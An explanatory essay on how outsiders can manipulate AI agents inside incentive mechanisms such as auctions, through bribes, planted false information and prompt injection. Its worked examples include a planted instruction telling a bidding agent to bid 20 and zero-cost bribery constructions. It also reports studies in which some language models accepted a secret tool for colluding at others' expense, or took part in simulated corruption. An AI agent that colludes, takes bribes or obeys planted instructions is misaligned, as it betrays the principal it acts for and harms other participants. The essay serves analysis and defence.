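# Outside manipulation of AI agents in incentive mechanisms

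## What an incentive guarantee promises, and whom it leaves out

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for participants who have private information and their own interests. It covers auctions, voting systems, tax schedules and bonus schemes. The designer starts from a desired result, such as selling a painting to whoever values it most, and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will bring it about, whereas much of economics takes the rules as given and predicts what people will do under them. Roughgarden (2016), in *Mechanism Design Basics*, calls the field "the science of rule-making" and begins with single-item auctions.

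A well-designed incentive mechanism often guarantees that, under stated conditions, each participant does best by telling the truth and following the rules, so the designer doesn't need to rely on anyone's good character. The guarantee covers only the participants in the designer's model, not an outsider who bribes a participant, feeds it false data or slips it new instructions during an auction.

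That gap matters more now that some participants are AI agents, systems usually built around a large language model that read messages, spend money and place bids on someone's behalf. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates the arrival of learning AI systems, as both participants in mechanisms and designers of them, to 2023. The theory appeals partly because incentives can work on an agent whose inner workings nobody understands. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) compares this to an auctioneer raising revenue without knowing how a human brain produces a choice. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has made the subject a research priority. The main motive given in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, is the hope of finding safety methods that keep working as models become more capable.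 Most of the dangers it lists come from the agents themselves, including deception, unforeseen actions, and collusion between models that are supposed to watch one another.

### Mechanisms, types and truthful reports

A *mechanism* is a set of rules, fixed in advance, that turns participants' messages or actions into an outcome and payments. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960, he described a communication system with a rule that assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and how much each bidder pays.

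A participant's *type* is its private information, including what it wants. A bidder's type is usually the most it would pay. The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. An employer is often both principal and designer, since it hires the agents and writes their bonus scheme. When AI agents bid in an auction, the two roles belong to different parties, since the auctioneer writes the rules and each firm is the principal of its own agent.

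A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when each participant does best by reporting its type truthfully and following the rules. The strong version of this property uses the notion of a *dominant strategy*, meaning a strategy that is best for a player whatever the others do. For a mechanism that simply asks each player for its type, Novikov gives the condition as an inequality, which with t for type reads:

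uᵢ(F(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ), tᵢ), for every i, tᵢ, t′ᵢ and t₋ᵢ.

Here F is the rule that turns reported types into an outcome, uᵢ measures how much player i likes an outcome, and t₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's reports. The left side is what player i gets by telling the truth, and the right side is what it gets by reporting the lie t′ᵢ. The words after the comma matter most because they list everything the guarantee ranges over.

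*Bayesian* incentive compatibility is weaker. It requires the inequality to hold only on average, given what a player expects about the others' types and assuming that the others are honest. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example that shows how much depends on those expectations. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20. All four combinations are equally likely, and each party knows only its own value. If a mediator sets the price halfway between the two reported values, a seller with value $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80, and so lies.

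Myerson repairs the plan. A party is eager if it is a seller with value $0 or a buyer with value $100. When both are eager, they trade at $50. When only one is, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager party a profit of $20. An eager seller now expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. Myerson adds in a footnote that this result requires the two to report separately. A leak is enough to undo the guarantee, even if the rules stay the same, because an eager seller who learned that the buyer had already reported $100 would expect about $67 from lying and only $50 from telling the truth.

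The *revelation principle* explains why the theory concentrates on truthful mechanisms. It states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism in which players report their types and the outcome is the same. To prove this, suppose that a player of type t sends the message m(t) in the original equilibrium. The new mechanism takes the player's reported type and sends the corresponding message on the player's behalf. A player of type t who claims to be t′ gets what the message m(t′) would have brought in the original mechanism. The player could already have sent that message and had no reason to prefer it, so honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism. Myerson extends the argument to hidden actions by adding a trustworthy mediator who collects reports and recommends what each person should do. Incentive compatibility then requires both honesty and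 obedience.

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only truthful mechanisms without missing anything other rules could achieve. It covers all possible rules, but only for a given set of players. If the model omits someone, a cleverer message format will not account for them.

### An agent that should bid 6

Suppose a firm values an item at $6,000 and sends an AI agent to bid for it in a second-price auction. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed this format in 1961, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, count it among the simplest incentive-compatible mechanisms. The agent's task is to maximise the firm's gain, which is $6,000 minus the price if it wins and zero if it loses.

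Bidding 6 is a dominant strategy. To see why, let B be the highest bid among the other bidders. The agent's bid affects whether it wins, but if it wins, it pays B whatever it bid.

- If B is below 6, winning brings a gain of 6 − B. A bid of 6 wins. Every other bid above B wins at the same price, and a bid below B throws the gain away.
- If B is above 6, winning means a loss. A bid of 6 avoids it, and so does any other bid below B. A bid above B wins the item for more than it is worth.
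- If B is exactly 6, the gain is zero whether the agent wins or loses.

No bid ever does better than 6. With rival bids of 4 and 8, the firm's gain comes out as follows.

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids 3 | Agent bids 6 | Agent bids 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The lecture notes for McGill University's *COMP/MATH 533*, a course on algorithmic game theory, prove the general case in the same way and add that a truthful bidder's gain is never negative. This second point may be more valuable to the firm, because an agent that bids 6 cannot leave the firm worse off than not bidding would.

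### What the proof takes for granted

The arithmetic is beyond dispute. It does, however, rest on three assumptions that appear nowhere in the working.

The proof assumes that the list of players is complete. The agent's payoff is either 6 minus the price or zero, as set by the auction, and nobody else pays the agent to win or lose. Other parties matter only through their bids, which B summarizes.

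Each player's type is fixed. If the item is worth 6 to the firm when the agent receives its task, it is still worth 6 when the agent bids. This assumption is usually harmless with a human bidder, but it is less clear what an AI agent's type is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could be either the parameters of the agent's neural network or the goal that the agent maximises. An instruction hidden in a web page can change the goal completely without changing the parameters. The goal is the more useful interpretation for an auctioneer, since bids depend on what the agent is pursuing at that moment.

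In the model, each player acts on its type. The proof shows that 6 is the best bid for a firm with value 6. Predicting that the agent will bid 6 also requires assuming that whatever chooses the bid has the right value and is trying to maximise the firm's gain.

Now suppose an outside party gets the agent to bid 20, and the highest rival bid is 9. The agent wins, and the firm pays 9 for something worth 6. The sale looks regular to the auctioneer. This is not a counterexample to the theorem, because bidding 6 was still the best thing the agent could have done for the firm. The theorem does not rule out the attack either. Its inequality holds for every player i, every type, every false report and every combination of reports by the others, but it does not apply to the outside party, who has no index i, no type and no message to send.

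Part of the guarantee survives. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do, so it remains best when an outsider controls one of them. A rival who values the item at 9 should still bid 9, but may gain less money by doing so. If the firm's agent had bid 6 and the remaining bidders had bid no more than that, the rival would have won at 6 and gained 3. If an outsider pushes the agent's bid up to 8, the rival still wins but gains only 1. At 20, the rival loses the auction and gains nothing.

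Bayesian guarantees are more fragile, because honest players can also lose their incentive to be honest. In Myerson's repaired plan, the eager seller is exactly indifferent between honesty and lying when the chance that the buyer reports $100 is one half. If the seller suspects that someone has tampered with the buyer's agent, and so thinks a report of $100 is even slightly more likely than that, lying becomes the better choice, whether or not any tampering has happened.

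### Outsiders, cheats and unlisted moves

An *outsider* is a party that can affect the result but is not a player in the designer's model. Whether a party is an outsider depends on the model, not on the party's character or location. A competitor is a player when it bids in the auction, but an outsider when it doctors a web page that the firm's agent will read, because the auctioneer's model includes neither that move nor a payoff from it. A *hijacked agent* is one whose behaviour now serves an outsider, or no known goal, instead of its principal.

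Security researchers have names for the common attacks. A *jailbreak* is input that makes a model break the rules it was trained to follow. A *prompt injection* is text placed in material an AI agent reads, which the agent follows as an instruction. *Poisoned input* is false or doctored data that someone plants where an agent or its training process will use it. These can overlap, but the differences matter in an auction. An instruction in an item description for bidding agents to offer 20 is a prompt injection, and an agent can follow it without breaking any rule from its training. A jailbreak may come from the agent's own user, with no third party involved.

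The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses "agent hijacking" more narrowly to mean prompt injection through outside data such as emails, websites and code repositories. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, although the number of successes differed sharply between models. The contest covered security in general rather than auctions, but it suggests that outside control of a bidding agent is more than a remote possibility.

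Economists have long known that real participants step outside the rules. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) disputes the claim that an equilibrium enforces itself because no player gains by departing from it alone. He objects that this claim assumes that players consider only the strategies the mechanism allows, and that some machinery reliably produces the specified outcomes. He therefore distinguishes the legal game from the "true game", which includes every feasible strategy, legal or illegal. Enforcement succeeds when players find illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones.

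This is considerably more realistic, but a cheat in Hurwicz's sense is still a player. A bidder who forges a document has a type, weighs gains against losses and can be deterred by a large enough fine. When an outsider hijacks a firm's agent, any fine for the agent's conduct falls on the firm, which did not choose that conduct, and the outsider pays nothing. The fine may still persuade the firm to protect its agent better, but it does not make the attack less attractive to the attacker. Hurwicz comes close to the problem in a story about officials who took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting. The story covers the officials' incentives but leaves out those of the people who bribed them.

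A different problem arises when an agent, faithful or not, finds a move that the designer never listed. UK AISI asks how well safety mechanisms hold up against unknown actions, and points to a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. Carroll showed that a linear contract, which pays an agent a fixed share of what it produces, is the best choice for a principal who does not know everything the agent can do. The result depends on there being no action, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the principal, and UK AISI is reasonably unwilling to assume this of AI agents. In this problem the list of moves is too short, but the list of players may be correct. A designer who learns of the missing move can add it and recompute the incentives. Learning that an agent might bid 20 does not help in the same way, since 20 was always a permitted bid.

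### Payoffs, beliefs and aims

An outsider can interfere with the bidding agent by three routes, and the firm's valuation of 6 is enough to tell them apart.

The outsider can change the agent's payoffs. Suppose the highest rival bid is 4, so an honest bid of 6 would bring the firm a gain of 2. The outsider offers the agent 3, in money or in whatever else it pursues, if it loses the auction. If the agent counts the bribe alongside the firm's gain, it does better to bid 0. The agent reasons soundly from correct information, but the sum it maximises includes a payment that the auctioneer's model left out. In principle, a larger payment from the other side could reverse the choice.

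An outsider can also change the agent's beliefs. Suppose a forged appraisal convinces the agent that the item is worth 10 to the firm. The agent bids 10 and beats a rival bid of 8, so the firm pays 8 for an item worth 6 and loses 2. A counter-payment would not help, because the agent is already acting in the firm's interest and needs better information. False information about the rivals would not cause this kind of harm in this auction, since 6 is the right bid whatever they do. A mechanism with only a Bayesian guarantee lacks that protection, so lies about the other players can do as much damage as lies about the item.

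The remaining route is to change the agent's aims. For example, an agent might obey an instruction in the item description to win at any price. It has taken no bribe and may know that the item is worth 6. But it no longer chooses its bid for the firm's benefit, so a better offer or a better appraisal may not change that bid. Real attacks will not always fit a single category. A planted note that the finance department has raised the limit to 20 is a false statement of fact, but an agent may also read it as an order.

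## Outsiders who pay the agent

In the earlier example, the outsider offered the firm's agent a payment of 3 to lose the auction. An outsider who can deal with several players at once can sometimes get the outcome it wants without paying anyone.

### Promises that never fall due

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an "interested party" who wants to influence a game that someone else designed. This party can promise the players payments that depend on what everyone does, but it cannot charge them, change the rules or forbid moves. The players trust the promises, and the interested party can see the moves. The only assumption about the players' rationality is that nobody uses a dominated strategy, meaning one that some other strategy always matches and sometimes beats. A set of promises is a *k-implementation* of an outcome if it ensures that such players reach that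 outcome and the interested party pays at most k.

In the main example, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on a server earns 6 if it is the fast one and 4 if it is the slow one. If both agents choose the same server, each earns half as much.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The two outcomes in which the agents choose different servers are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its move alone. But neither agent has a dominant strategy, so they may well choose the same server. Suppose the interested party wants agent 1 on the fast server and agent 2 on the slow one. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 the same payment if both choose slow.

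| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Fast is now dominant for agent 1, which earns 13 instead of 4 or 6 instead of 2. Slow is dominant for agent 2, which earns 4 instead of 3 or 12 instead of 6. The agents end up in the top right cell, where no promise applies, so the interested party pays nothing.

The trick works for any Nash equilibrium of a finite game. In equilibrium, each player already has good reason to play its part as long as the others play theirs. The outsider only has to supply a reason for the cases where someone else strays, and once everyone has a dominant strategy, nobody does. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the price of bringing about an outcome z as

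k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, xᵢ is any move it could make, and z₋ᵢ is what the others do in z. The price is the sum of the most each player could gain by abandoning z alone. It is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. Getting both agents onto the fast server costs 2, because each would gain 1 by leaving alone.

The same sum shows that an outsider can manipulate a second-price auction without paying anyone. Suppose the firm values the item at 6 and faces a single rival who values it at 4. Getting the firm's agent to bid 0 against an honest rival costs the outsider 2. But the agent bidding 0 and the rival bidding 10 is a Nash equilibrium, because the rival wins for nothing and the firm could win only by paying 10. So an outsider who can see the bids promises the agent 100 for bidding 0 if the rival bids anything other than 10, and promises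 the rival 100 for bidding 10 if the agent bids anything other than 0. Bidding 6 is dominant for the agent when payoffs come only from the auction, but if both bidders count these promised payments, and bids cannot exceed 20, complying is dominant for each of them. The item then goes to the bidder who values it less, the seller receives 0 instead of 4, and the outsider owes nothing because both bidders complied.

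This example treats the bidders' values as known. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a related result for private values in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which extends the second-price rule to several goods. An outsider can make bidders report as if they wanted goods only in certain bundles, again at no cost, provided that the auction never gives a bidder goods that add nothing to its reported value. Suppose one bidder wants only good a, at 5, and another wants only good b, at 4. If they report honestly, each gets its good for free. If both treat a and b as an inseparable pair, the first bidder wins the pair and pays 4, while the other gets nothing. The seller's revenue rises from 0 to 4, so the seller might be glad to make the outsider's promise itself.

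Free steering works only if the players believe the promise and the outsider can see their moves. When players have private information that their moves do not reveal, there are some equilibria that an outsider cannot bring about, however much it pays. If agent 2 malfunctions and picks the fast server, the outsider owes agent 1 the full 10. The two agents could also collude to share the fast server and split 16, instead of the 10 they would otherwise earn between them. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave failures, collusion and competition between several outsiders for later work.

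### A bribe that pays only if it fails

Some blockchain systems obtain facts about the outside world by vote. In the simplest scheme, SchellingCoin, each voter who sides with the majority earns a reward P, and everyone else earns nothing. Voters are meant to choose the truth because they expect others to do so. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a way to take over such a vote for free. He credits the idea to Andrew Miller.

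Suppose P is 10 and an attacker wants a false answer, X, to win. The attacker promises 11 (P plus a small amount, epsilon) to everyone who votes for X, but only if X loses.

| | Vote for the truth | Vote for X |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | 10 | 11 (0 without the bribe) |
| Most others vote for X | 0 | 10 |

Voting for X now pays more in both rows, so self-interested voters all choose it, X wins, and the attacker owes nothing. With 101 voters, X can lose with at most 50 votes, so the attacker must convince the voters that it could pay 550, but it keeps the money. The voters don't have to expect the attack to succeed, because the attacker pays those who voted for X if it fails. The result also follows from Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, which gives a unanimous vote for X a price of zero because it was a Nash equilibrium before the attacker arrived.

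Buterin considers several repairs. One is to let the next round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the current round, so that an attacker has to corrupt all future rounds as well. But an attacker who actually pays for one distant round gives voters in every earlier round a reason to go along with the attack. Paul Sztorc's simpler repair requires a large deposit from each voter and takes more of it from voters in the minority when the vote is closer. If the deposit is 1,000, the attacker has to promise more than 1,000 instead of more than 10. The attacker then needs about a hundred times as much capital, although a successful attack still costs nothing. Voters might also try to exploit the attacker by agreeing that just under half of them will vote for X, which would earn the group both the reward and the bribe. That agreement fails because each voter does better by always voting for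 X.

The system still cannot recognise a bribed vote, because if 80% of voters report B, the record looks the same whether B is true or the attacker paid them. In a follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin therefore relies on people outside the vote. Anyone may challenge a result by depositing 50P, or 500 in this example. The system then splits into two copies, one for each answer, and its users decide which copy to keep using. In the copy with the true answer, honest voters earn 50, voters for X lose 100, and a successful challenger gains 500. To keep a voter on X through a challenge, the attacker would have to promise more than 150, and would have to pay it because X has lost.

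This is the strongest defence, but it assumes that users know the truth and will abandon the false copy. Buterin accepts that people cannot do this for every small question and that simple machines cannot do it at all. The machines would have to follow the copy whose currency traded at the higher price, and an attacker with enough money could distort that price for a while.

Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, relies on appeals instead. It draws a small jury at random, and each appeal brings in a jury about twice as large. *Accord* (2026) notes that this makes the cost of bribery grow exponentially. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* describes a pilot in which jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed a "doge", the dog from an internet joke. Attackers offered the jurors real P + epsilon bribes, and smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain,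 guaranteed the payments.

In theory every juror should have accepted, but only 33 of the 163 votes with a guaranteed bribe supported the attacker's side. In one case the attacker won the first two rounds, then lost 14–0 in a third with no bribe. Kleros suggests that jurors wanted the project to succeed, found the offer too much trouble to understand or did not trust the attacker's code. Several jurors said that the bribes were too small. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the pool consisted of only 49 accounts, many of them probably belonging to enthusiasts. An AI juror might also find it much easier to check the attacker's code.

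### Two paymasters

A bribed agent takes payment from both the designer and the briber. Economists call this *common agency*. Several principals each offer a contract to the same agent, and none of them controls what the others offer. The designer can't just add the briber to the model as a second principal and apply the revelation principle as before.

The usual proof of the revelation principle discards any option that the agent never uses in equilibrium. *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) shows that with two principals, the equilibrium can depend on such an unused option. In the paper's example, the agent has only one possible type. Each principal controls one decision, with options A, B and C, and can let the agent choose from a menu. Four of the nine possible combinations are enough to show the problem.

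| Principal 1's decision | Principal 2's decision | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | A | 5 | −1 | 10 |
| C | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both principals offer a menu of B and C. The agent picks B from each, and everyone gets 1. Principal 2 would like to impose A and get 2, but the agent would then pick C from principal 1's menu, leaving principal 2 with −1. So principal 2 doesn't impose A, and the agent never has to pick C.

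If truthful reports of the agent's type replace the menus, each principal must settle on a single decision, because an agent with only one possible type has nothing to report. Principal 1 can't offer B while keeping C available. If it chooses B, principal 2 switches to A, so the outcome in which everyone gets 1 is no longer an equilibrium. The outcome in which both principals choose C and everyone gets 0 remains an equilibrium.

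A firm's contract with its agent could contain a similar unused option, such as a reward for reporting bribes. If the reward deters bribers, the agent never claims it. If a designer then deleted the clause because nobody used it, outsiders might start offering bribes again.

Martimort and Stole identify two further difficulties. The agent's choice of messages can coordinate the principals' decisions in a way that reports of its type cannot, although adding a source of randomness solves this. More seriously, one principal may want the agent to lie to the other, much as a briber would, and honest reporting can then fail to be an equilibrium.

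Epstein and Peters (1999), in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, restore the principle by having the agent tell each principal both its type and what the other principals are offering. Those offers may themselves depend on such reports, which could create an infinite regress, but Epstein and Peters construct a set of messages large enough to contain the whole sequence. This set is very hard to use in practice. Under Martimort and Stole's alternative, the *delegation principle*, principals offer menus of outcomes and let the agent choose, without any messages. They can reach any equilibrium this way that they could reach by communicating with the agent. An analyst can find one principal's best menu by holding the other's fixed and using the ordinary revelation principle.

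Menus are enough when there is a single agent. When several agents deal with several principals, *Private disclosures* shows that principals who can privately inform agents can reach outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot, and it develops a new revelation principle for that setting. All of these models require the analyst to know that the other principal exists. When an outsider secretly bribes the agent, the designer faces a common-agency problem but mistakes it for one with a single principal.

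### What a bribe means to an AI agent

Money can corrupt a human employee because the employee keeps it, but an AI agent's earnings normally belong to its principal, so an offer of cash may not influence the agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can respond to the contract.

Who is harmed depends on who receives the payment. If the outsider pays the firm, an agent that maximises the firm's income may be right to count the payment as income, and the auctioneer is the victim. If the outsider offers something that the agent's own objective rewards, such as points in a game or help with a task, the agent has a motive to act against the firm. An empty promise typed into a chat is closer to false information or an instruction than to a payment.

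An outsider may also pay someone other than the agent or its principal. In a simulated shop, *CAVEAT* (2026) moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, and an AI shopper's purchases of it rose from 0 of 60 to 48 of 60. A real seller would pay the platform for such a slot and the agent would earn nothing, so the seller would be buying influence over the agent without bribing it.

Recent experiments come close to testing bribery but do not offer an agent a third party's money to betray its principal. The closest is *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which offered competing language models a secret tool for colluding at other players' expense. In one test, each model received the offer ten times in a row, and the experimenters ran 20 such sequences. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every time, while Claude 4.5 always refused. When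 the experimenters added increasingly strong moral objections, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 40%, but the other two kept accepting. Claude still refused when given strategic arguments for the tool. The reward was an advantage in the game, which each model was already trying to win, so the test is better evidence of willingness to cheat for a goal than of willingness to take money. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

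In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a small and deliberately comic study, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a card holding $5 of real money and told them to spend it on anything they liked. Seven refused, some of them suspecting fraud, and one stalled. The other three gave the money to charity, one with a human completing the payment. One agent chose a digital-rights group when it had its memory of a user who worked in security research, and Médecins Sans Frontières when it did not. The gift had no conditions, however, and an agent's refusal to type in a card number does not show that it would refuse a bribe.

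Bribery can also arise among agents when no outsider offers anything. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) put language models in official roles in simulated governments and had another model look for corruption, including bribes and kickbacks. Corruption appeared in 30% of GPT-5-mini's runs under one form of government and 75% under another. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure ranged from 0% to 60%. These rates also include fraud and rigged procurement, and the agents were playing fictional roles. Still, the large differences within each model suggest that the surrounding institution affects how readily an agent joins a corrupt exchange.

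### Working out the price

Unlike with other kinds of interference, the designer can estimate the price of a bribe in advance from the mechanism's own payoffs. In the second-price auction, bribing the firm's agent to lose to an honest rival bid of B costs 6 − B. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) considers an attacker on Ethereum who pays validators, the participants who confirm transactions, to leave so that the attacker's share of the vote grows. The best bribe in that analysis is 9.23 ether, or about $34,225, per validator.

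*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that bribing participants to join an attack can cost much less than they would lose if it succeeded, because a small participant hardly affects the result. Suppose 1,000 participants would each lose $100 from a successful attack, and each one who joins raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Joining costs each participant an expected 10 cents, so bribes totalling a little over $100 could persuade them all to join an attack that would cost them $100,000.

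The effect of a bribe also depends on its conditions. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares bribes for taking part in an attack with bribes that pay only if the attack succeeds. When the briber pays only for success, honesty remains an equilibrium, but so does everyone accepting the bribe. When the briber pays for participation alone, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Confiscating cheats' deposits can make it one again, but everyone accepting the bribe can still be an equilibrium too. That second equilibrium becomes cheaper to sustain as the attack becomes more destructive, because the deposits are in the currency that the attack devalues. For example, a cheat with a deposit of 100 tokens worth $1 each stands to lose $100, but only $10 if everyone expects the attack to cut the token's price to 10 cents.

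The effect of a bribe also depends on the mechanism. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) tested an attack on Bullshark, a protocol for agreeing on the order of transactions. The attack succeeded 66.3% of the time when one malicious validator bribed three honest ones, compared with 58.21% for four malicious validators. On another protocol, Mysticeti, the same bribe made no difference.

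A designer can therefore compare rules by what it costs to corrupt them, and set deposits or fines accordingly. Monderer and Tennenholtz give a formula for the cost of steering players to a single outcome, but prove that finding the cheapest way to steer them into a set of outcomes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The estimate also depends on how the agent weighs a payment, which may have little to do with the amount. Of the ten Kleros jurors who voted more than once on cases involving these bribes, eight always voted the same way. The estimate is too low for an AI agent that refuses every bribe and too high for one that gives in to a worthless promise. Even a correct estimate is only an upper limit on what an outsider needs to spend, since hijacking the agent may be cheaper than paying it.

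## Outsiders who feed the agent false information

A deceived agent still serves its principal, but it acts on false information that an outsider has planted. Economists have studied mechanisms that keep working when participants hold unusual or mistaken beliefs. In an auction, these mechanisms protect a bidder from lies about its rivals but not about the item being sold.

### Beliefs about the other players

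In Myerson's repaired trading plan, a small change in the seller's beliefs about the buyer made lying profitable. A designer rarely knows what participants believe about one another, let alone what they believe about one another's beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2005) object in *Robust mechanism design* that mechanism design theory assumed too much common knowledge about such beliefs, and ask what a designer can achieve whatever the participants believe.

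A mechanism is *ex post incentive compatible* if each player does best by reporting truthfully whatever the others' types are, provided that the others also report truthfully. This is stronger than Bayesian incentive compatibility but weaker than dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, which requires truthful reporting to be best even when others lie. Bergemann and Morris show that when the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types, an ex post incentive compatible mechanism is necessary and sufficient to achieve it whatever the players believe. The equivalence can fail in other settings, including some where payments must balance.

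When each player's value depends only on its own information, a mechanism is ex post incentive compatible exactly when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. The second-price auction meets this condition, so the firm's agent does best by bidding the firm's true value, whatever an outsider tells it about rivals.

The theory does assume, however, that a player knows its own *payoff type*, the part of its private information that bears on what outcomes are worth. *Robust virtual implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) makes this assumption explicit, while placing no restriction on a player's beliefs about others. A review that exaggerates the item's quality undermines the assumption. The theorem still holds if the agent's type is defined as whatever it believes the item is worth. An agent that believes the item is worth 8 then has type 8, and bidding 8 is its dominant strategy. But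 this doesn't help the firm, whose gain depends on the true value of 6.

### Bidding 8 for an item worth 6

Suppose that the highest rival bid, B, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and that a planted review convinces the agent that the item is worth 8. The agent bids 8 instead of 6. Since its bid affects only whether it wins, the mistake matters only when B falls between 6 and 8, where the agent wins and pays B for something worth 6. The expected loss is

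∫₆⁸ (B − 6)/10 dB = 2²/20 = 0.2.

With values in thousands of dollars, that is $200. An honest bid of 6 would have earned the firm 1.8 on average, so the false review costs it a ninth of its expected gain. An error of size e costs the firm e²/20 on average, provided the mistaken value is between 0 and 10. This holds for underestimates too, since an agent that believes the item is worth 4 misses profitable wins at prices between 4 and 6, which again costs 0.2.

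A small error e causes a small expected loss because it has only an e/10 chance of changing the result, and the average loss when it does is e/2. The expected loss is therefore e²/20, so halving the error cuts it to a quarter. This depends on the rival bids being spread out. If they cluster just above 6, a small exaggeration will turn many harmless defeats into bad purchases.

An outsider who also controls the highest rival bid can ensure that the error costs the firm money every time. The outsider sets that bid just below 8, so the firm pays almost 8 for an item worth 6.

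| Agent believes | Expected loss, rival bid random | Loss, outsider sets rival bid |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.0125 | almost 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.05 | almost 1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | almost 2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | almost 4 |

Controlling the rival bid multiplies the damage by ten when the agent's belief is 8, and by forty when it is 6.5. It also leaves the agent's budget as the only limit on the damage. With random rival bids, even an absurd overestimate costs only 0.8, because an agent that always wins pays 5 on average. The seller is the obvious suspect, since it collects the higher price and could submit the rival bid under another name. However, a seller who misjudges the agent's belief and bids too high ends up buying its own item.

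Even without a controlled bid, the false review may hurt a rival more than the firm. Suppose the firm has one rival, which bids its true value. The review then costs the firm 0.2 and the rival 0.6, because the rival sometimes loses an item it should have won and otherwise pays 8 instead of 6. The seller gains 0.6 of the combined 0.8 loss. The other 0.2 is wasted because the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

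### When one bidder's information matters to everyone

The rival in that example earned less, but it could not end up paying more than the item was worth to it. It loses this protection when values depend on other people's information. Companies bidding for drilling rights are a standard case, because each company's survey says something about how much oil all of them would find. Bergemann and Morris use a simple formula for such values. If player i has the signal θᵢ, the item is worth

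θᵢ + γ Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ

to that player, where γ measures how much the others' signals matter.

Suppose γ is ½, the firm's agent has a signal of 2, and a single rival has a signal of 6. The item is then worth 5 to the firm and 7 to the rival. In the *generalized Vickrey auction*, the bidders report their signals and the item goes to whoever values it most according to the formula. The winner pays what the item would be worth to it if its signal were just high enough to win. The rival could have won with any signal above 2, so it pays 2 + 1 = 3 and gains 7 − 3 = 4.

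Now a planted survey raises the firm's signal from 2 to 5. The rival still wins, but the price rises to 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, so it overpays for an item worth 7, although it followed the rules and nobody deceived it directly. It may not notice, because the false signal also raises its own estimate of the item's value to 8.5. If the rival knew about the planted survey, it would do better to report a signal below 5 and lose. Honest reporting was the rival's best policy only if the firm's report was true, and a deceived agent that reports sincerely breaks that condition just as a lying agent does.

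With more bidders, an error of e in one signal moves every other bidder's value by γe. Bergemann and Morris prove that a mechanism can reliably tell a bidder's types apart, whatever the bidders believe, only if the absolute value of γ is below 1/(I − 1), where I is the number of bidders. With 11 bidders, γ must be between −0.1 and 0.1. Under this condition, a false signal moves the other bidders' values by less in total than it moves the deceived bidder's value. When γ is larger, any two types of a bidder might rationally send the same message in any mechanism, so the designer cannot be sure of treating them differently.

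### The limits of ex post guarantees

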